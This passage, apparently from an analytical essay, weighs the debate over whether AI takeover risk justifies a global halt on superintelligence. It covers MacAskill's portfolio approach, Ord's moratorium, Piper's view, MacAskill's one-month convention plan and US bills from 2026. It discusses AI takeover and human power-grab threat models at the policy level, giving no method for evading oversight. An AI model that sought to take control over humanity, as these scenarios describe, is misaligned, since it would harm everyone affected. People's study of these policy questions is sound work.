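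Harms also thinks that complaints about overconfidence miss the book's thesis, which is about what would happen, not how sure readers should be. He says Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic because of years of failed attempts at a solution, and that no short introductory book should make a newcomer equally pessimistic. That is a fair defence of their pessimism. But critics who think people might well survive are disputing the prediction itself, and they can use a probability to express how strongly they dispute it.

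The distinction exposes a problem with comparing 2.6% to the book's conditional claim. Three of the five escapes (never building superintelligence, finding better methods and shutting it down in time) prevent the condition from being met. By Bentham's Bulldog's figures, the chance that the other two both fail is roughly 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%.

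## Whether a moderate risk calls for a global halt

MacAskill puts the risk of AI takeover at 1–10%, and he thinks any figure from 1% to 40% calls for the portfolio approach, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. He considers many of the measures easy wins and thinks people should be pushing for most of them now. Bentham's Bulldog, whose own estimate was 2.6%, agrees.

MacAskill worries about more than AI takeover. Commenting as wdmacaskill, he puts existential risk at a little under 20%, which includes futures where people survive but lose nearly everything that could have made the future good. This could happen if a small group used AI to seize power, so he wants measures against AI takeover that don't make a human takeover more likely.

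### What he meant about regulation

MacAskill's short review quoted the book's demand that it become illegal for AI companies to "charge ahead" as they have been doing. He replied that this was extremely unlikely to happen, could do harm if governments implemented it poorly, and distracted from better plans. The passage helped mislead Bensinger, who also thought MacAskill opposed government monitoring of computing power. Habryka agreed that MacAskill's sentence, read literally, implied "a kind of crazy worldview", but he thought MacAskill had meant to reject an immediate worldwide ban with crude rules such as the eight-chip limit. Shlegeris called Bensinger's description a straw man. He thought MacAskill considered the AI companies reckless but was more optimistic about what happens when people are careless.

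MacAskill confirmed that he had worded the sentence badly, and said he supports monitoring computing power. He wants the option to slow AI down later, but leaned towards thinking that faster progress was mildly good at the time, though he kept changing his mind. He reasoned that an intelligence explosion that began earlier would start with fewer chips, so a shortage of computing power would slow it more. He also thought society would recognise the risks sooner and have longer to work on aligning stronger AIs.

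Speeding up now and slowing down later is a consistent position, but it requires knowing when to switch. MacAskill argued for this before METR estimated that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled. By his own reasoning, speeding up may already have stopped helping.

### The objections to a halt

In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports Yudkowsky's answer to the charge that a halt is politically hopeless. He thinks safety advocates undermine themselves when they warn that AI might end life on Earth and then ask companies to accept voluntary audits. He argues that a ban would match the warning and that the public already dislikes AI. Piper cites a Pew survey in which 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned, but she says she has no idea who is right about public opinion.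 Even if Yudkowsky is right, public concern in America would not be enough to produce an agreement with China.

MacAskill also worries about a halt that stops only the leaders. Laggards would catch up, so more competitors would be racing if development resumed before anyone had solved alignment. MIRI tries to prevent this by binding both the United States and China and by banning the research that laggards would need. MacAskill's objection therefore applies mainly to a halt that has gaps or collapses early. The philosopher Toby Ord raises a version of the objection that applies even if everyone complies. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, he said that chips could pile up during a moratorium while developers crowded just below the limit, ready to race when it ended. He suggested extending the restrictions to the few companies that make chipmaking equipment. MIRI would have governments monitor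 new chips, but monitoring alone wouldn't stop chips from piling up.

MacAskill illustrates the charge of distraction with his attempt to persuade a potential donor to start funding AI safety. The donor took AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The conversation failed because the donor equated AI safety with stopping AI, and thought that was a dumb idea that would never happen. MacAskill suspects that an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* was largely responsible. A commenter on his post concluded instead that someone who dismisses stopping AI so easily may not take the risk seriously at all.

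Some evidence suggests that demands for a ban needn't crowd out smaller ones. On 16 September 2026, in the same month as a bill to ban superintelligence, the American advocacy group ARI joined organizations including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute in a letter to the Senate (ARI 2026). They asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The letter shows that both campaigns can run at once, but not how much money or attention one takes from the other.

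MacAskill fears that people who accept the book's picture may centralize AI development so tightly that a human coup becomes easier. This danger is greatest when a halt ends, because nobody is developing superintelligence while it lasts. MIRI's researchers suggest that a single, globally monitored project might then take over development, and whoever controlled that project would have extraordinary power. But leaving companies alone could also concentrate power. Ord points out that if progress suddenly accelerates, a company with a one-year lead can end up many years ahead, measured at the earlier pace of progress.

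Harms denies that enforcement requires a global surveillance state. He thinks governments can track chips while leaving almost everyone's privacy nearly intact. That is plausible for chips, which are expensive and mostly sit in data centres, but the ban on research would require closer monitoring of the people able to do it.

MacAskill's remaining worry is that people may give up, as he says some do about climate change, if they hear that only a decades-long international ban can save them and think it will never happen. He adds that this would not justify misleading anyone about one's views, and he is "pretty agnostic" about whether Yudkowsky and Soares do more good than harm by spreading theirs. By contrast, the commenter who criticized the donor also argued that people have to try for a pause whether or not it is realistic.

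Collier also writes that more mainstream AI safety organizations see the chip limits as policies that nobody could implement and that would "tank the global economy" if somebody did. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms questions the economic claim, arguing that most people own none of the chips and could keep using today's AI and finding new uses for it. He accepts that NVIDIA's share price would fall, and that people would miss out on growth if the next generation of AI were both lucrative and safe, but he says that missing out on growth is different from getting poorer.

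This is a good answer to the claim that a halt would permanently wreck the economy. It is weaker on the transition, because a sudden stop to data centre investment could cause a recession even if every existing model kept running.

### Whether the size of the risk decides the strategy

Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of doom and MacAskill is not, but it doesn't follow that this is why they campaign for a halt and he prefers a portfolio. A small calculation, with figures invented here for illustration, shows why.

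Let *r* be the risk if people do nothing more, and *k* the share of it that the portfolio would remove. Let *h* be the chance that campaigning wins a global halt, and *s* the share of the risk that a halt would remove. If people can pursue only one strategy, the portfolio would remove *rk* and the campaign would remove *rhs* on average. Suppose *h* is 0.05 and *s* is 0.8. Then *hs* is 0.04, so the campaign would remove 4% of the risk on average.

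| Risk (*r*) | Share the portfolio removes (*k*) | Portfolio removes | Campaign removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.02 | 1.9 points | 3.8 points |
| 95% | 0.4 | 38 points | 3.8 points |
| 10% | 0.4 | 4 points | 0.4 points |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |

Because *r* multiplies both sides, it cancels out, so the campaign is better whenever *k* is below 0.04, whatever the size of the risk. The size of the risk does matter to whether a halt would be worth the sacrifice if people could get one. With these figures, a halt would remove 76 percentage points of risk if the risk were 95%, but only 8 if it were 10%, and the sacrifice would be much the same.

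MacAskill discusses the view in the last row of the table. He says someone could logically believe that the chance of ruin is 10% and that only a global moratorium can reduce it, but he doesn't know anyone who does. One reason may be that beliefs about *r* and *k* tend to go together. People who say 10% often do so because they think ordinary safety work is effective, while those who find alignment nearly hopeless think the danger is great and such work does little.

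But the view can make sense. Suppose someone is 90% confident that alignment will be easy, but thinks that if it is hard, nothing short of stopping will help. That person's overall risk estimate is moderate, but almost all the remaining danger is in the hard cases, where MacAskill's portfolio would be useless. To defend his strategy against this person, MacAskill would have to show that his measures work in those cases. One commenter on his post disputes that they do, doubting that the "easier wins" would bring takeover risk below even 50%.

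Bensinger gives a different argument for halting at moderate risk. If you were loading your family onto a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, he writes, you would get them to stop. The analogy is a strong reason to think a 10% risk is high enough to justify a halt, but a weaker reason to campaign for one, because a family can refuse to board, while nobody can stop AI worldwide just by deciding to. Bensinger partly allows for this when he says that if the plane were the only one leaving a war zone, you would be desperate to find a better option and hopefully loud about how dire things looked.

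He also denies that the two efforts compete. If he is right, people can support both. In the third row of the table, if a halt would remove the same share of whatever risk the portfolio left, adding the campaign would remove about 0.24 percentage points more. If takeover killed everyone, that reduction would prevent about 19 million expected deaths.

MacAskill would reply that the campaign weakens the portfolio. With the same figures, the campaign does more harm than good if it reduces the portfolio's effect by more than a sixteenth, lowering *k* from 0.4 to below 0.375. Losing a donor who could have doubled the field's philanthropic funding might well do that, as might a badly worded law that turned politicians against all AI regulation. But public support for a ban might make politicians more willing to accept audits, which would raise *k*. Anecdotes aren't enough to determine which effect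 is larger.

### Two moderates who favour a ban

Piper finds the book's case unproved. She remained uncertain after reading it whether people could shape an AI's goals well enough to survive. She also expects AI companies to fail to build a general superintelligence. She still concludes that no company should be allowed to try, and that the United States should work with other countries to stop anyone else. If Microsoft had a nuclear weapons programme, she says, people wouldn't spend long discussing whether the company was exaggerating its progress.

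Her argument is about who is entitled to take the risk, so it doesn't require the risk to be high, and she doesn't estimate its probability. Like MacAskill, she doubts that a halt is feasible. She isn't optimistic that the world will give up what AI researchers promise unless it has proof that superintelligence is possible, near and impossible to control.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion is credible but unlikely, and his median date for AI capable of taking over the world is 2038. He still wants a moratorium on superintelligence. Even a 1% chance of extinction means roughly 80 million expected deaths, and he thinks the decision belongs to most of humanity, not to Silicon Valley. He prefers the word "moratorium" to "pause" because a pause suggests that development will resume automatically, while a moratorium continues until society decides there is a compelling case for ending it. He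 hasn't decided what the limit should be, but mentions a ceiling on AI's abilities, a cap on their yearly growth, and a cap on the computing power that AIs can use to do AI research.

He also disputes that an agreement between the United States and China is hopeless, although he thinks an immediate deal on AI that improves AI would be harder. Leaders now have to extrapolate to see the danger. If progress is gradual, they will later be able to look at what existing systems do, and may then agree to a deal out of self-preservation.

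Verification remains the main obstacle. Ord recalls that the Cold War powers sawed nuclear-capable bombers in half and left the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. That method took years of thought to devise, and he says many who now call verification impossible have spent less than a day on the question. The example shows that unlikely-sounding methods can work, though counting bombers on a runway is easier than detecting secret research on better algorithms.

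Ord combines his moratorium with a broad portfolio of other work, including some that will be useful only if powerful AI arrives late. His method is close to MacAskill's, but he is much more willing to include a ban.

### MacAskill's alternative

MacAskill has proposed a pause of his own, though a very short one. Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*, a list kept by the research group that published the proposal, dates "A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion" to 26 January 2026. It works as follows:

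1. Governments define in advance a threshold that marks the start of an intelligence explosion. Benchmarks and economic indicators guide a panel of experts, who decide when AI has crossed it.
2. The United States commits beforehand to pausing its most advanced AI development for one month at that point.
3. During the month it hosts a convention. Other countries may send delegates if they verifiably pause too and don't, for example, steal model weights.
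4. Delegates draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds, and how to protect democracy once machines can do the work of soldiers and police.

The threshold has to come before AI poses a serious takeover risk, and before one country becomes so powerful that others can no longer threaten it. MacAskill wants to wait until the threshold because the danger will be clearer by then and better AI can help with the deliberations. A definite threshold would also give politicians a moment to act in a process that would otherwise keep speeding up. The United States could pause for a month and still be ahead if its lead were longer than that, and the delegates could extend the pause if they needed more time.

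He admits that the plan fails if AI crosses the threshold and advances far beyond it within days, or if the leader is barely ahead of its rivals. A commenter raised the opposite problem, that everyone might wait for an intelligence explosion that never comes and neglect dangers that build up gradually. MacAskill thinks the best alternative is to regulate as many of these issues as possible now, but that would mean acting without the clearer evidence and AI advice available later.

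A month is also very little time for technical work. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer, has argued that the first part of a pause may achieve less than later parts, because a good future requires solving several problems at once. If four problems each have an even chance of being solved without a pause, and every ten years of pause halves each problem's chance of remaining unsolved, then by his formula the chance of solving all four rises from 6% to 32% in the first decade and to 59% in the second, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first. His argument concerns a near-best future, which requires more than avoiding takeover, but the same reasoning would apply if safe superintelligence required several separate breakthroughs.

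A convention could still be far more valuable than a month of research, because its main purpose is to reach decisions. Wei Dai himself thinks the last bit of time humanity needs to reach a sound decision about AI would be enormously valuable. The plan's success therefore depends heavily on how much governments prepare before the month begins. If companies automate AI research in 2027, as some forecasters expect, that preparation would have to happen almost immediately.

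### How unlikely a halt looks in December 2026

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would do much of what the book asks within the United States. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, and commit the country to seeking international agreements. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) noted that people in industry and government were already calling for a pause on the most advanced development.

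The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it, but thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress and noted that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Milder bills were also moving slowly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

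The bill also illustrates MacAskill's worry about poor implementation. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the sponsors' account implies that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If so, the bill goes further than MIRI's agreement, which lets people keep existing models. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and unilateral, though he wants an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, even one lasting years, may be necessary.

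By December Congress had more moderate options. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals, none of them law, that would let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft and is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let a federal AI centre limit how fast the companies' models gain new abilities. The centre could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

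That last power is very close to the mechanisms MacAskill wants for slowing an intelligence explosion. The book's defenders can support it too, since Yudkowsky and Soares want governments at least to create the option of halting later, though they consider that insufficient. Hashim and colleagues mention a voter poll that found support for a presidential candidate who would back an AI slowdown.

These events make an American slowdown seem much more likely than it did when the book came out. They are weaker evidence against MacAskill's claim that a worldwide ban is "extremely unlikely". Congress has passed none of the bills, and none would bind China. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the government emergency powers to halt development, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in mid-2028,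 after the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect a company to be able to replace all its human researchers.
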